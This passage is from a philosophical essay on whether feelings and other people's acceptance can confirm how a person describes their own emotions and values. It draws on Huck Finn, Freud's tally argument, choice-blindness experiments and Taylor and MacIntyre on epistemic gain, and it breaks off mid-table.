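In a later paper, also titled *Moral Worth*, Arpaly presents her Huck as one possible interpretation and says that her argument needs only the motives she describes, whether or not Twain's character has them. That is enough for a theory of when people deserve praise, but not to show that feelings really do limit descriptions. Twain's own life provides better evidence of that. Holton quotes Twain's memory of seeing, at the age of ten, a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him for doing something awkwardly. Twain believed that the man had a right to do it, yet it seemed "somehow wrong, though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain". He wrote this about fifty years later, and his adult views may have coloured the memory. But if it is roughly accurate, the boy's feeling counted against the only description he then had.

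### Emotions that outlast a judgement

Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant if it persists even though the person judges it unwarranted. Someone may sincerely believe that a flight is safe and still be terrified on the plane. Similarly, Gendlin's partygoer may know that a rejection would leave them no worse off than going home without trying, and still be afraid. Such cases support the reply from resistance because they show that sincerely thinking "there is nothing to fear" does not always end the fear.

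They do not show that the emotion is right about the world. Fear of flying is no evidence that the plane is dangerous, but it shows that "I don't mind flying" is false. Huck has a recalcitrant emotion later in the novel. Bennett notes that Huck feels to blame for something he knows he had no hand in, and that Huck concludes nobody should listen to their conscience. Huck did feel guilty, but he would be wrong to infer from this that he was to blame.

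Arpaly contrasts Huck with people who hold liberal views but cross the road when someone of another race appears. Their unease is good evidence against "I feel the same about everyone", but it is less clear that it shows they don't value equality. A woman who is ashamed of her unease and makes herself stay on the same side of the road may value equality more than someone who has never felt uneasy or thought about it. People can hold a strong evaluation that conflicts with some of their own feelings. Bennett makes a related point about conduct, that a mother may be right to act against her pity when her sick child clings to her and screams as she tries to hand him to the doctor. He therefore refuses to give his sympathies a "blank cheque", although he thinks people should test their principles against them.

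A feeling's resistance to a description bears most directly on what people say they feel. It bears on what they value only to the extent that the value involves the feeling. Mara could not love her father in the ordinary sense while feeling nothing for him, but she could value fairness towards a colleague she dislikes.

### The toy model with resistance

In the toy model of Mara's state, any description came to fit if she repeated it often enough. To add resistance, suppose that her feelings also pull her state, v, back towards a baseline b. This need not be a raw feeling that she has never interpreted. It is only where her state would return if she stopped using the new description. In each round, v now moves a fraction k of the way towards the description I and a fraction r of the way towards b:

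new v = v + k(I − v) + r(b − v)

Her state stops moving when the two pulls are equal, which is when k(I − v) = r(v − b). Solving for v gives:

v = (kI + rb)/(k + r)

The final gap between the description and her state is r/(k + r) times the distance between I and b. Suppose k is 0.3 and r is 0.1, with the baseline at 0 and "love" at 10. Her state moves to 3 after one round, 4.8 after two and about 6.9 after five. It settles at 7.5, which leaves a gap of 2.5 however often she repeats the word.

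Fit after repetition is now informative because it depends on the baseline, b. If b were 8, "love" would leave a gap of 0.5, while "resentment", at −10, would leave a gap of 4.5.

The model also helps distinguish feelings that resist a description from those that are only slow to follow it. A slow feeling keeps moving toward the description, whereas a resistant one stops before reaching it. The two may look alike after a week or two, so a single early failure to feel as described is weak evidence of resistance. Mara could also test her feeling by no longer using the word. If her baseline is 0 and repetition has raised her feeling to 7.5, it will fall to about 2.6 after ten rounds without the word. If her baseline is close to "love", her feeling will hardly change.

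Even in the model, a feeling can resist a description only to a limited extent. When someone applies the description more intensely, k is higher, and a k of 0.9 would shrink the gap in the original example from 2.5 to 1.

### Feelings that earlier descriptions have shaped

A more serious difficulty is that, as Taylor himself holds, interpretations partly constitute feelings. If years of calling her visits a duty have shaped how Mara feels about them, then testing the description "love" against her feelings may just mean comparing a new interpretation with an old one.

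The same difficulty appears in the model if the baseline can move. Suppose b drifts one per cent of the way towards Mara's current state in each round. The gap, which stopped at 2.5 when the baseline was fixed, now falls to about 1.2 after a hundred rounds and below 0.3 after three hundred. If feelings eventually adapt, their resistance only delays the point at which any description fits.

Bennett describes a man whose feelings may have adapted completely to his doctrine. The eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards taught that God justly condemns sinners to eternal torment, and that the saints in heaven will not pity them because the saints will know that such pity is not fitting. Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy had little place in Edwards's life, since Edwards thought that people could adjust their pity to suit an authority. If Edwards felt no pity for the damned,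 this was no evidence for his doctrine, because the doctrine may have removed the pity.

In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) raises the same problem about Huck. Jim says that if his children's owner won't sell them, he will get an abolitionist to steal them. Huck feels sorry for the owner, whom he has never met, but shows no sympathy for Jim's wife and children. Near the end of the novel, after slave catchers have locked Jim up, Huck's friend Tom Sawyer turns the rescue into a cruel game. Jim damages his teeth on a piece of candlestick the boys have put in his food, and rats bite him. Huck goes along with all this and shows no concern. Clarke concludes that because Huck's principles often shape his sympathies, his sympathies cannot reliably check his principles.

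The last chapters are weak evidence for this. Holton thinks Twain stops portraying Huck's psychology carefully there, and Clarke himself favours reading them as an allegory of American race relations after the Civil War. But Huck's sympathy for the slave owner comes in the same episode that Bennett and Arpaly rely on, and is harder to dismiss.

The best answer is that a check needs to be independent only of the description being tested, not of all interpretation. People learn their native language entirely from other speakers, yet they can still hear that a sentence is wrong, even one they have just spoken. Their sense of what is correct can come from anywhere except the sentence they are judging.

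Huck's sympathies differ in this respect. He feels sorry for the owner because he thinks of Jim's children as property, so this sympathy cannot support the idea that they are property. His affection for Jim grew out of their life together on the raft, not out of the belief that slaves are property, which would, if anything, have discouraged it. Clarke is right that Huck's sympathies as a whole are not a reliable check, but his affection for Jim can still count against the view that helping Jim is wicked.

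Years of talking about duty may have shaped Mara's feelings, but she can still use them to test "resentment", a word she has never applied to herself. Her feelings are a poorer test of "duty", and after a year of calling her devotion love, they will be a poor test of "love" as well. In the model with a drifting baseline, b moves by only about 0.2 during the first five rounds, so it is a fairly steady standard for a new description, but not for one that Mara has repeated hundreds of times. A description that is accurate by this standard is accurate about her feelings as they were when she started trying it.

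Resistance to a description can be independent and still come from the wrong source. A woman whose parents taught her that anger is ugly may recoil from the word "angry" even when it describes her accurately. She dislikes the thought of being an angry person, which has little to do with whether she is one. She could try a milder word with similar consequences, such as "fed up", and see if her discomfort disappears. She could also ask what she feels like doing to the person concerned. If she wants to shout at him, her dislike of the word comes from a prejudice about anger and is no evidence that she isn't angry.

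### Evidence against a description and evidence for it

Resistance is much better evidence that a description is wrong than that one is right. If Mara sincerely applies "resentment" over several weeks, in different moods, and still looks forward to seeing her father, she has good reason to drop the word or at least qualify it, but she hasn't learned from this which word is right.

A description that meets no resistance may still be wrong. Huck's relief when he decides to report Jim looks like the bodily easing that Gendlin tells therapists to watch for, but it lasts only until Jim calls after the canoe. Gendlin could reply that Huck was relieved to have ended a quarrel with his conscience, not to have found words for what he felt. That is plausible, but Huck was in no position to tell the difference at the time. Contact with Jim exposed the mistake. A description that someone tries out only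 in the abstract may therefore meet no resistance because nothing has yet aroused the relevant feeling. People can also come to accept false descriptions of themselves without sensing that anything is wrong.

In other cases there may be no strong feeling to arouse. Arpaly's later paper describes a man called Ted, who says he doesn't care much about morality, because he drinks, gambles and sleeps around. He does care that people should not be miserable and that his friends should be happy. When his friend Clarissa is in a crisis, he buys her a drink to help her relax and talk, even though he believes drinking is immoral. Arpaly stresses that such a case need not involve strong emotion, since people can care about something for a while without feeling anything. Ted's view of himself is at least misleading, but the evidence against it is how he treats Clarissa, and he may never feel that he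 has described himself badly.

Several descriptions may also fit the same feelings. Mara's pleasure in the evenings with her father is compatible with love, with gratitude for her childhood and with simple enjoyment of his company. If her feelings resist none of these descriptions, they rule out some others but don't single out one of the three.

When a feeling resists one description, this can still give some support to another by ruling out a rival. Suppose Mara suspects that she stayed late only because she dreaded her own empty flat. Then a friend moves in with her, and her brother offers to take over the visits. If she misses the evenings with her father as much as ever, the suspicion was wrong, and "love" has passed a test that it could have failed. She should then be more confident in the word, but she has compared it only with descriptions that occurred to her or that other people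 suggested.

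## Whether accepting an interpretation confirms it

Many of the descriptions people try out for themselves come from someone else. Mara began to call it love after her cousin pointed out how long she stayed at her father's flat. Someone checking that description would probably ask Mara, and she might answer, "Yes, that's me." Acceptance here means a person's agreement that a description offered by someone or something else is right. Therapists and friends routinely rely on it, as do developers who ask people to approve an AI-written description of their values. Acceptance is weaker evidence the more often people would also agree to a wrong description.

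Psychoanalysts and their critics have argued for a century about whether accepting an interpretation confirms it. More recently, psychologists in Sweden have tested this by secretly altering people's answers and seeing whether they object.

### Freud on the patient's yes and no

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, told his patients things about themselves that they did not know. In an example from *Constructions in Analysis* (Freud, 1937), the analyst tells a patient that he once thought of himself as the sole owner of his mother, that the arrival of another baby disillusioned him, and that his feelings towards her were mixed from then on. Freud called this a construction, because the analyst pieces together a forgotten part of the patient's childhood from dreams, passing remarks and behaviour. He compared the work to an archaeologist's, but believed that in the mind all the essentials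 survive. He therefore thought that a construction could be right or wrong about the patient's past.

Freud was answering a critic who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose" by treating a patient's agreement as proof that an interpretation is right and his disagreement as resistance that also proves it right. Freud replied that analysts take neither answer at face value. A yes may be sincere, but it may also be empty, or a convenient way to keep the analyst from discovering something else. It has value only if the patient then produces new memories that complete and extend the construction. Freud thought a no was worth even less. In his view, the patient is occasionally right to disagree, but more often he is resisting, or objecting to what the construction leaves out. Tucket (1994) quotes Freud's statement that a construction is only "a conjecture which awaits examination,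 confirmation or rejection".

This is more careful than the critic allowed, but it still favours the analyst. Freud says a no can safely be interpreted only as a sign that the construction is incomplete, and an analyst can keep an incomplete construction and add to it. In *Adolf Grünbaum* (1983), Von Eckardt reports a similar complaint by Frank Cioffi, who thought Freud stated his hypotheses narrowly at first and read them more loosely once the evidence went against them. Freud does describe one way a construction can fail. If the patient seems untouched by it, says neither yes nor no, and nothing further develops, the analyst admits the mistake. But a patient who says "No, that isn't me" has surely given a clearer sign of error than one who says neither.

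Freud also trusted some indirect signs. When a patient said "I didn't ever think that", he took it to mean that the analyst was right about the patient's unconscious. But people say much the same thing when they hear a surprising falsehood.

### The tally claim and the objection from suggestion

In lectures he gave during the First World War, Freud had already conceded that analysis works partly by suggestion. Patients believe the analyst because they are attached to him, and would otherwise give his arguments little weight. Freud even thought an analyst could easily turn a patient into a disciple of a mistaken theory. But he held that this affects only the patient's intellect, not the illness. He thought patients resolve their conflicts only if what the analyst tells them to look for corresponds to something real in them.

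In the standard English translation, the analyst's ideas must "tally" with what is real in the patient, and the American philosopher Adolf Grünbaum named the reasoning the Tally Argument. As he reconstructed it in 1984, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their illness.
2. Patients make a lasting recovery only if they gain this insight.
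3. This patient has made a lasting recovery after analysis.
4. So the interpretations that this patient came to accept were, on the whole, correct.

The patient's agreement does no work in this argument. Freud relied on the recovery because he knew that agreement was cheap.

Grünbaum objected that the second premise is unsupported. People recover without any treatment, with treatments based on different theories, or because they expect to get better. *The "Tally Argument" and the Validation of Psychoanalysis* describes this as the classic charge against Freudian theory, since we can explain a patient's recovery without mentioning repression or insight. If recovery is not evidence for the interpretations, the patient's assent, dreams and recollections may all reflect what the analyst hoped to hear.

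Freud also replied that the analyst examines the patient's attachment and dissolves it before the treatment ends. Beliefs that depended on it should then collapse. This is the best part of his case, because it exposes those beliefs to a test they could fail. But the same analyst conducts the test, using further interpretations that the patient may also accept on trust. It would be stronger evidence if the patient still held the beliefs after a year with a therapist from a rival school.

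*Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?* disputes Grünbaum's claim that Freud relied heavily on this reasoning, and fairly compares the reasoning to that of modern evangelists. An evangelist might argue, for example, that only the true faith can stop a man drinking, and that this man has stopped, so his faith is true. The objection from suggestion stands whether or not Freud relied on the argument, because analysts who do not appeal to recovery still have to explain why a patient's agreement should count as evidence.

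### Stories that fit

The American psychoanalyst Donald Spence thought that analysts had confused two kinds of truth. In *Narrative Truth and Historical Truth* (1982), he said that an interpretation has historical truth if it corresponds to what happened, and narrative truth if it turns the patient's life into a coherent and satisfying story, connecting things that had seemed unrelated. Patients can tell immediately whether a story satisfies them, but they learn very little from this about what happened in early childhood. Spence also thought that a construction may become truer for the patient as the patient and analyst repeat it and build on it.

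Saying "Yes, that's me" to an interpretation can be good evidence of its narrative truth but poor evidence of its historical truth. Freud's standard sometimes shifted between the two. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Constructions in Analysis*, he expected a correct construction to leave the patient with a sense of conviction, which a good story can produce by itself.

In *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis* (2012), Grünbaum argues that a good fit is not enough, because a theme shared by two events in someone's life never shows by itself that one caused the other. He imagines a woman, Agnes, who visits Falling Water, a famous house by Frank Lloyd Wright, without having heard of it. That night she dreams for the first time of a house just like it, down to the details of the interior. It is reasonable to think the visit shaped her dream. But Grünbaum sees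 ordinary houses every day, whether or not he dreams of one, so if a house appears in his dream, he has no reason to attribute it to those he saw the day before. The themes match in both cases, but only Agnes's visit made a difference to what she dreamed.

Grünbaum applies this to Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who was obsessed with a punishment in which rats bore into the victim's body. When the patient was a small boy, his father had beaten him for biting someone, and Freud traced the obsession to this beating. Rats also bite, so the explanation fits neatly, but Grünbaum denies that this fit shows the beating caused the obsession.

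The same caution applies to explanations of why people value what they do. Suppose a therapist tells Mara that she visits her father so often because she failed to visit her grandmother in hospital. The themes match, and Mara may tearfully agree. But if she visited her father just as often before her grandmother fell ill, guilt about her grandmother probably made no difference. Her agreement deserves more weight when the question is what the visits mean to her now, because on Taylor's view her understanding of them is part of what they mean to her. Even then, she might find the story moving and forget it within days.

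### Answers that researchers secretly reversed

In therapy, there is rarely an independent record of what the patient felt or valued, so nobody can count how often patients accept mistaken interpretations. Experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that somebody has switched the outcome of one's own choice, avoid this problem. In the first study, published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes presented the other face as the one they had chosen. Participants often failed to notice and explained why they preferred the face they had not chosen.

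Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used the method on moral attitudes. They recruited 160 people walking through a park to rate twelve statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

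The trick used a slip of paper that carried the original statements and was lightly glued over part of the first page. The page underneath carried reversed versions of some of them. When participants folded the first page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now found the same mark beside a statement that governments should be permitted to. The experimenter then asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which had been reversed.

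Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including cases in which they said only at the end of the experiment that something had felt wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued well for the reversed position. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and all agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

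People noticed more reversals when their first answer had been more extreme, but they still missed nearly a third of those at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general noticed no more of them than the rest. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a political survey during a Swedish election campaign in which participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers.

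### Attitudes a week later

The study in the park ended with the interview, so it could not show whether the reversed answers had any lasting effect. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that tested this, with 140 and 232 participants recruited at Lund University. Participants used a tablet to mark, on a line from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with each of twelve policy proposals, such as having the state take over running elementary schools from local municipalities.

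The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. The tablet had moved two of these answers across the midpoint, so that agreement became disagreement or the reverse. Half the participants only had to state the position shown, and the other half also had to give reasons for it. Participants could press a button to change an answer. They all rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

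Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. When they had accepted an alteration, their later ratings often followed it:

| Share of ratings on the opposite side of the scale from the first answer | Experiment 1, minutes later | Experiment 1, a week later | Experiment 2, minutes later | Experiment 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
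| Altered but corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

After a week, the accepted answers had moved an average of about 10 points among people who had only stated the false position and about 20 among those who had also given reasons for it.

A false record can therefore become partly true. Suppose a woman rates her support for a proposal at 75, but the tablet shows her answer as 25. She accepts this, gives reasons for it, and a week later rates her support at 55. The record was 50 points off at first and is now 30 points off. It still misstates her original answer, but it describes her current view better than it described her earlier one. Spence made a similar point about constructions, and in the toy model a description can come to fit Mara because she has used it.

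Comparing accepted answers with corrected ones exaggerates the effect, because people tended to correct the answers they were most confident about. A fairer test compares all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones, because the tablet changed a random selection of answers. On that comparison, the alteration moved attitudes by 12 or 13 points within minutes and roughly 5 to 7 points after a week. This effect is smaller but still good evidence that the false record caused the change.

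The evidence that giving reasons deepens the change is weaker. Participants who had to give reasons also corrected more of the alterations, so the answers they accepted may have differed from those the other group accepted. Across all the altered answers, giving reasons added only about 3 points, which could have been chance. People who talked longer about an accepted answer did not shift further.

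Other experiments have had mixed results. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that people's preferences between faces changed within seconds, but Strandberg and colleagues report that the effect had disappeared a week later. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in how people in Argentina intended to vote. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

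### How much a yes is worth

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much acceptance should change our minds. Suppose that people accept a correct record of their answers 95% of the time, which is an assumption, and a reversed record 50% of the time, as in the Swedish experiments. Suppose also that a given record is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the person says yes, the chance that it is right is

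0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%.

If the person says no, the chance that it is wrong is

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05) ≈ 91%.

At the election survey's detection rate of 22%, a yes raises the chance that the record is right to only about 55%, while a no still raises the chance that it is wrong to about 81%. A no is then much better evidence than a yes, which is the opposite of Freud's ranking.

Freud could reply that his patients had a motive to deny painful truths, and that people reading out their views on school policy do not. If patients rejected 40% of correct constructions and 50% of incorrect ones, a patient's no would be almost no evidence that a construction was wrong. But Freud would need to find out how often patients reject correct constructions, and he cannot do that by assuming his own are correct.

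The estimate is based on survey answers and may not apply to strongly held values. Someone may care deeply about children's education but have only a vague view on who should run the schools. In the second experiment, participants' average confidence was 77 out of 100 in the answers they corrected and 58 in those they accepted. Mara probably wouldn't read out "I don't care what happens to my father" and calmly explain why. Strandberg and colleagues say that little is known about whether accepting false feedback about their values would change people's behavior.

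The park study gives some reason for caution about this difference, because its general principles sound closer to what Taylor calls strong evaluations, and participants missed reversals of those too. But agreeing with a sentence on a clipboard is different from having lived by it. Hall and colleagues are also reluctant to conclude that the accepted answers expressed no real attitudes, because they say that would imply that half of Swedes had no articulated views on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

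### Noticed and unnoticed changes

The participants who corrected their altered answers read a false statement about themselves, rejected it, and kept roughly the attitude they had started with. Their feelings may have resisted a description that did not fit them, or they may simply have remembered where they had put their mark. People who scored better on a short test of analytical thinking corrected more alterations, and Strandberg and colleagues leave open whether memory or a richer set of beliefs explains this.

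Even participants who corrected a false answer sometimes shifted towards it. Among those asked for reasons, people who spent longer on an answer before correcting it ended up closer to the false position. Strandberg and colleagues had the impression that these participants often began to argue for the false answer before rejecting it.

The unnoticed changes are harder for a defender of resistance to explain. Hall and colleagues point out that if people had moral gut feelings about these issues, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. This counts against the idea that feelings reliably expose a false description. But the participants may have had relevant feelings that reading out a sentence about surveillance didn't arouse. A man whose employer had once read his private messages might have reacted more strongly.

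Participants also showed signs of resistance that fell short of correcting an answer. In the Argentine experiment, people were less confident about altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration. In the Swedish experiments, the shifts shrank by a third to a half over the week, much as Mara's state in the toy model drifts back when she stops using a new word. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that the participants' other attitudes may have reversed part of the shift, but that family, friends and the news may also have done so, or the memory of the false answer may have faded. Only the influence of their own attitudes would be resistance in the relevant sense.

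### Better signs than assent

Freud was right to care about what comes after a person accepts an interpretation. If a description is correct, the person may be able to add things that nobody suggested. Mara might remember that, before her father's sight began to fail, she turned down a job abroad because she would have missed him.

However, memories can also change to fit a description. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 volunteers watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The experimenters secretly changed some of the answers and then discussed them with the volunteers. Volunteers who accepted a changed answer often remembered the film that way afterwards. New memories are therefore most useful when something else can confirm them. If Mara finds the letter in which she declined the job, and she gave her father as the reason, her cousin's suggestion cannot have influenced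 what she wrote in the letter.

Conduct is often easier to check. Tucket recommends that analysts form specific hypotheses that predict consequences, because these are easier to evaluate. Mara's cousin, for example, could predict in writing that Mara will keep visiting even if her brother takes over the evenings. The prediction is a better test if visiting requires her to give something up and nobody is watching. Her conduct before her cousin spoke is safer evidence of how she felt then, since accepting the word "love" may have changed what she does now.

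A person's acceptance of an interpretation is also better evidence for it if it survives a challenge. Another cousin, whom Mara trusts just as much, might tell her on a different day that she visits because she is afraid of being alone. If she agrees just as readily and drops the idea of love, neither answer is much evidence. Mara might also lose her original reason for believing the first description, by learning that the first cousin tells everyone in the family that they are devoted to their parents and has no idea how long Mara stays. If she still thinks "love" is right, she should be able to say what else supports it, such as the job she turned down. Fluent reasons alone would not be enough, because participants in the Swedish experiments gave those for views they had never expressed.

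## Judging a change of self-interpretation as a gain or a loss

Resistance and acceptance test one description at a time, but we can also judge a change from one description to another. Mara, for example, stopped calling her visits a duty and began to call them love, and we can ask whether she was right to do so. Taylor thinks we can often answer such questions without first settling what the person really felt. If he is right, premise 1 of the argument that there is nothing to get right is false, because one self-interpretation could be better than another even if there were no independent fact for either to match.

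A change that leaves a person understanding something better is an epistemic gain, even if the new view is not final. Taylor defends this idea in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, which begins with disagreements between people and later turns to people who change their minds about themselves.

### Starting from what a person cannot disown

Taylor reports that most students in a beginners' philosophy class will say they are subjectivists about morality. The dispute over abortion seems to support them, since each side treats its own starting point as self-evident. Taylor thinks these students expect too much of an argument. They assume that to show someone wrong, you must derive your conclusion from facts or principles that anyone has to accept. He calls this the apodeictic model. On this model, you have nothing to say to an opponent who clear-headedly rejects your first principle.

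Taylor prefers a model he calls "ad hominem", in which an argument starts from what a particular person already accepts or could not lucidly reject. He does not mean the usual sense of attacking a speaker instead of what they say. His example is the Nazis, who did not openly deny that murder is wrong. They claimed that their victims were not really of the same species, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others. A critic can show that these excuses are false without first having to prove that murder is wrong.

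For Taylor, the values a person cannot disown are those they have to acknowledge once they are clear about themselves, not simply whatever they cannot help wanting, such as an addict's cigarettes. He therefore thinks that anyone who changes their moral views through this kind of reasoning also comes to understand themselves better.

Students often ask Taylor for "criteria". He takes them to want a consideration that clear-headed people on both sides must accept and that is enough to settle the dispute. They believe that no consideration meets both conditions in a deep dispute. In *Content and Context in the Philosophy of Charles Taylor*, DeSouza (1998) quotes Taylor's answer from *Sources of the Self* that he could no longer understand any moral argument if he set aside everything that moves him morally. Similarly, Mara could not decide between "duty" and "love" if neither her father nor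 her obligations mattered to her.

### MacIntyre on crises of understanding

Taylor still needs to explain how we can decide between two views without such criteria, and he credits Alasdair MacIntyre with the central idea. In *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (2006, first published in 1977), MacIntyre describes ordinary people who suddenly find that they have misread their own lives. A man believes his employers value him highly, but they fire him. Someone falls out of love and cannot understand how they were so mistaken about the other person. Evidence that seemed to support one interpretation turns out to allow rival ones. For example, the man's boss may have left him alone for years out of indifference, which he may have mistaken for trust.

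Corfield (2006), in *More about MacIntyre*, quotes MacIntyre's account of how such a crisis ends. The person constructs a new story that explains both how they could reasonably have held their old beliefs and how those beliefs misled them so badly. The old story then becomes part of a larger one.

*Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019) summarises three requirements that MacIntyre later listed for resolving a crisis. The person must solve the problem that caused the crisis, explain why their former view was open to such a failure, and show how the solution and the explanation fit into a larger story. Lutz points out that swapping one belief for another would not be enough, because people in a crisis have also lost trust in their own judgement. The man who lost his job needs to know why he misread his boss, or he will have no reason to trust his reading of his next boss.

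### Explaining a rival's failures and successes

Taylor takes from MacIntyre the idea that we can judge the move from one view to another. We usually compare theories by scoring each one separately on how well it deals with the facts. Taylor thinks we can also ask how well the holders of each view can explain the other view.

Sometimes people who hold Y can explain X's difficulties better than people who hold X. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they looked in vain for something that kept a cannonball moving after it left the cannon. On Galileo's view, and on later theories of inertia, this continued motion needs no explanation. These theories account for both the cannonball's motion and the Aristotelians' failure to explain it.

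The same argument can favour one self-interpretation over another. Suppose a journalist thinks he misses deadlines because he is lazy. He has to keep making exceptions, since he works late on his garden and answers letters the day they arrive. If he realises that he dreads his editor's verdict, he can explain both the missed deadlines and why "lazy" never fully fit his behaviour.

In other cases, people who hold X cannot explain why Y succeeds. Before Galileo, many thinkers saw science as understanding the order of the universe and finding one's proper place in it, so they could dismiss better machines as irrelevant. Taylor admits that if the two sides had argued before either had any results, neither would have won. But everyone recognises that knowing one's way about something, as a mechanic knows an engine, is a kind of understanding. The older thinkers gave this kind a minor place and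 assumed it could never lead to exact and universal truths. When it did, they could neither deny nor explain its success, while Galileo's successors faced no matching problem.

Taylor finds a moral parallel in changing attitudes to suffering. He cites Michel Foucault's description of the torture and execution of a parricide in the eighteenth century. People at that time also thought pain was bad, but they believed that a horrible crime disturbed the order of things and that only a horrible punishment could restore it. Once people had good reason to give up this belief, they had one less reason to think that something outweighed the badness of pain. Taylor concludes that the change in values was partly rational, although he allows that it had other causes, some perhaps sinister.

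Success is weaker evidence for a new self-interpretation than for a new physical theory. Suppose a woman who thinks she is bad with people decides she is only shy, and soon makes several friends. Her old view cannot easily explain this, but her new view may have helped her make the friends, whereas believing in inertia does not help keep a cannonball in the air. Her success shows that she could get on with people, but it does not show that "shy" already described her better.

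These arguments work only if the two directions of change differ. Taylor says that no similarly plausible story could present the move from Y back to X as an advance, and notes a parallel idea in the work of the German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat. Taylor's claim suggests a reversal test, by which a change is a gain only if nobody could defend the reverse change equally well.

### Joe and Pete

In the arguments above, we learn that a change from X to Y is a gain by seeing that Y does better than X. Taylor thinks we can sometimes reason the other way. If we know that the change removed an error, we can infer that Y is better.

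Taylor begins with perception. He imagines walking into a classroom and seeming to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. He shakes his head, rubs his eyes and looks again, and the elephant really is there. His first impression, "maybe a pink elephant, maybe not", was much more likely to be true than his second, "definitely a pink elephant". But he trusts the second more because he knows that rubbing his eyes and looking carefully improve his perception.

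Joe's case is meant to work the same way. Joe is unsure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that love rules out resentment. He then sees that a person can feel both, and the resentment no longer keeps him from recognising how strong his love is. According to Taylor, Joe is confident that "I certainly love Anne" improves on "I'm not sure whether I love Anne" because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

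Pete's case involves a change in values. Pete screamed at his parents, behaved arrogantly towards his younger siblings, and was resentful and unhappy all the time. His parents told a social worker that he seemed to feel constantly cheated of his rights, and Pete now agrees. He had felt in a confused way that his family owed him more because he was the eldest, although he would never have endorsed such a principle. Once he recognised this belief, he could no longer hold it. He thinks he behaved unjustifiably, and he has changed his mind about what family members owe each other. Taylor says Pete is confident he has grown morally.

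Pete's case matters more for the puzzle about self-interpretation, because the other tests would probably not have revealed his mistake. "They're cheating me" fitted his feelings well. He would have felt no resistance when trying it out, and he would have agreed if a friend had suggested it. His new view may also fit him now, since his feelings and values have changed. We can still say he was right to change, because he gave up a belief that conflicted with his own idea of fairness.

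Taylor thinks this is the most common form of practical reasoning. A friend talking to Joe, or a social worker talking to Pete, offers an interpretation that exposes the confusion, and the person makes the step by accepting it. The error may also be a contradiction, or the neglect of a consideration whose importance the person cannot dispute. Mara's cousin pointed out such a consideration when she mentioned how long Mara stayed after the washing-up. This gave Mara a better reason to reconsider "duty" than her sister would have given by merely calling her cold, because that would not have identified any mistake in what Mara thought.

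### Less false, but not final

An argument of this kind can show only that one view is better than another. Taylor says that Y is "less false" than X, whatever else turns out to be true. He does not claim that Y is better than every other view, and a later view, Z, may improve on Y. Taylor quotes MacIntyre, who says that the most anyone can claim to have is "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far".

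MacIntyre illustrates the point with Hamlet and Jane Austen's Emma. Emma realises that she has misread her friend Harriet's social position and comes to share Mr Knightley's view. As Corfield notes, nothing in the book suggests that she might have to revise this view too. Hamlet's crisis, by contrast, casts doubt even on his standards for judging what is true. Lutz takes MacIntyre's lesson to be that people who get through a crisis should not return to the naive certainty they had before it. By this standard, Joe sounds too much like Emma when he says that he "certainly" loves Anne. His view is better than before, but discovering one mistake about his feelings gives him little reason to be certain that he has made no others.

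We can work out what such comparisons imply by listing the errors in each of three self-readings. Suppose Joe moves through these:

- X: "I'm not sure whether I love Anne, because I resent her."
- Y: "I love Anne, and I also resent her."
- Z: "I love Anne, and what I resent is the job that keeps her away."

Suppose also that Joe is never resentful when Anne is on holiday, and that Z is right about what bothers him. X then contains two errors: that resentment is a reason to doubt love, and that Joe's resentment is directed at Anne. Y contains only the second error, and Z contains neither. Each step removes one error and adds none, so Z also improves on X. Y was already a gain over X, even though Y was partly wrong and Joe had not yet thought of Z.

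More generally, let E(X) be the set of errors in X. The step from X to Y is a clear gain if

E(Y) ⊂ E(X),

which means that every error in Y was already in X, and X contained at least one more. The reverse step would then add an error without removing any, so the change passes the reversal test. Steps like this can never lead back to where they began, because the set of errors gets smaller each time.

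Joe might nevertheless change his interpretation several times and end up where he began. At first he thinks that he simply loves Anne. Then he remembers how often he is angry with her, and decides that he resents her and so cannot love her. When he notices how much he misses her, he concludes that he can't tell what he feels. A friend points out that he drops everything when she calls, and he goes back to saying that he simply loves her.

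| Joe's self-reading | Its error |
|---|---|
| "I love Anne and don't resent her" | It leaves out his resentment |
| "I resent Anne and don't love her" | It leaves out his love |
| "I can't tell what I feel" | It treats clear signs of both as unclear |

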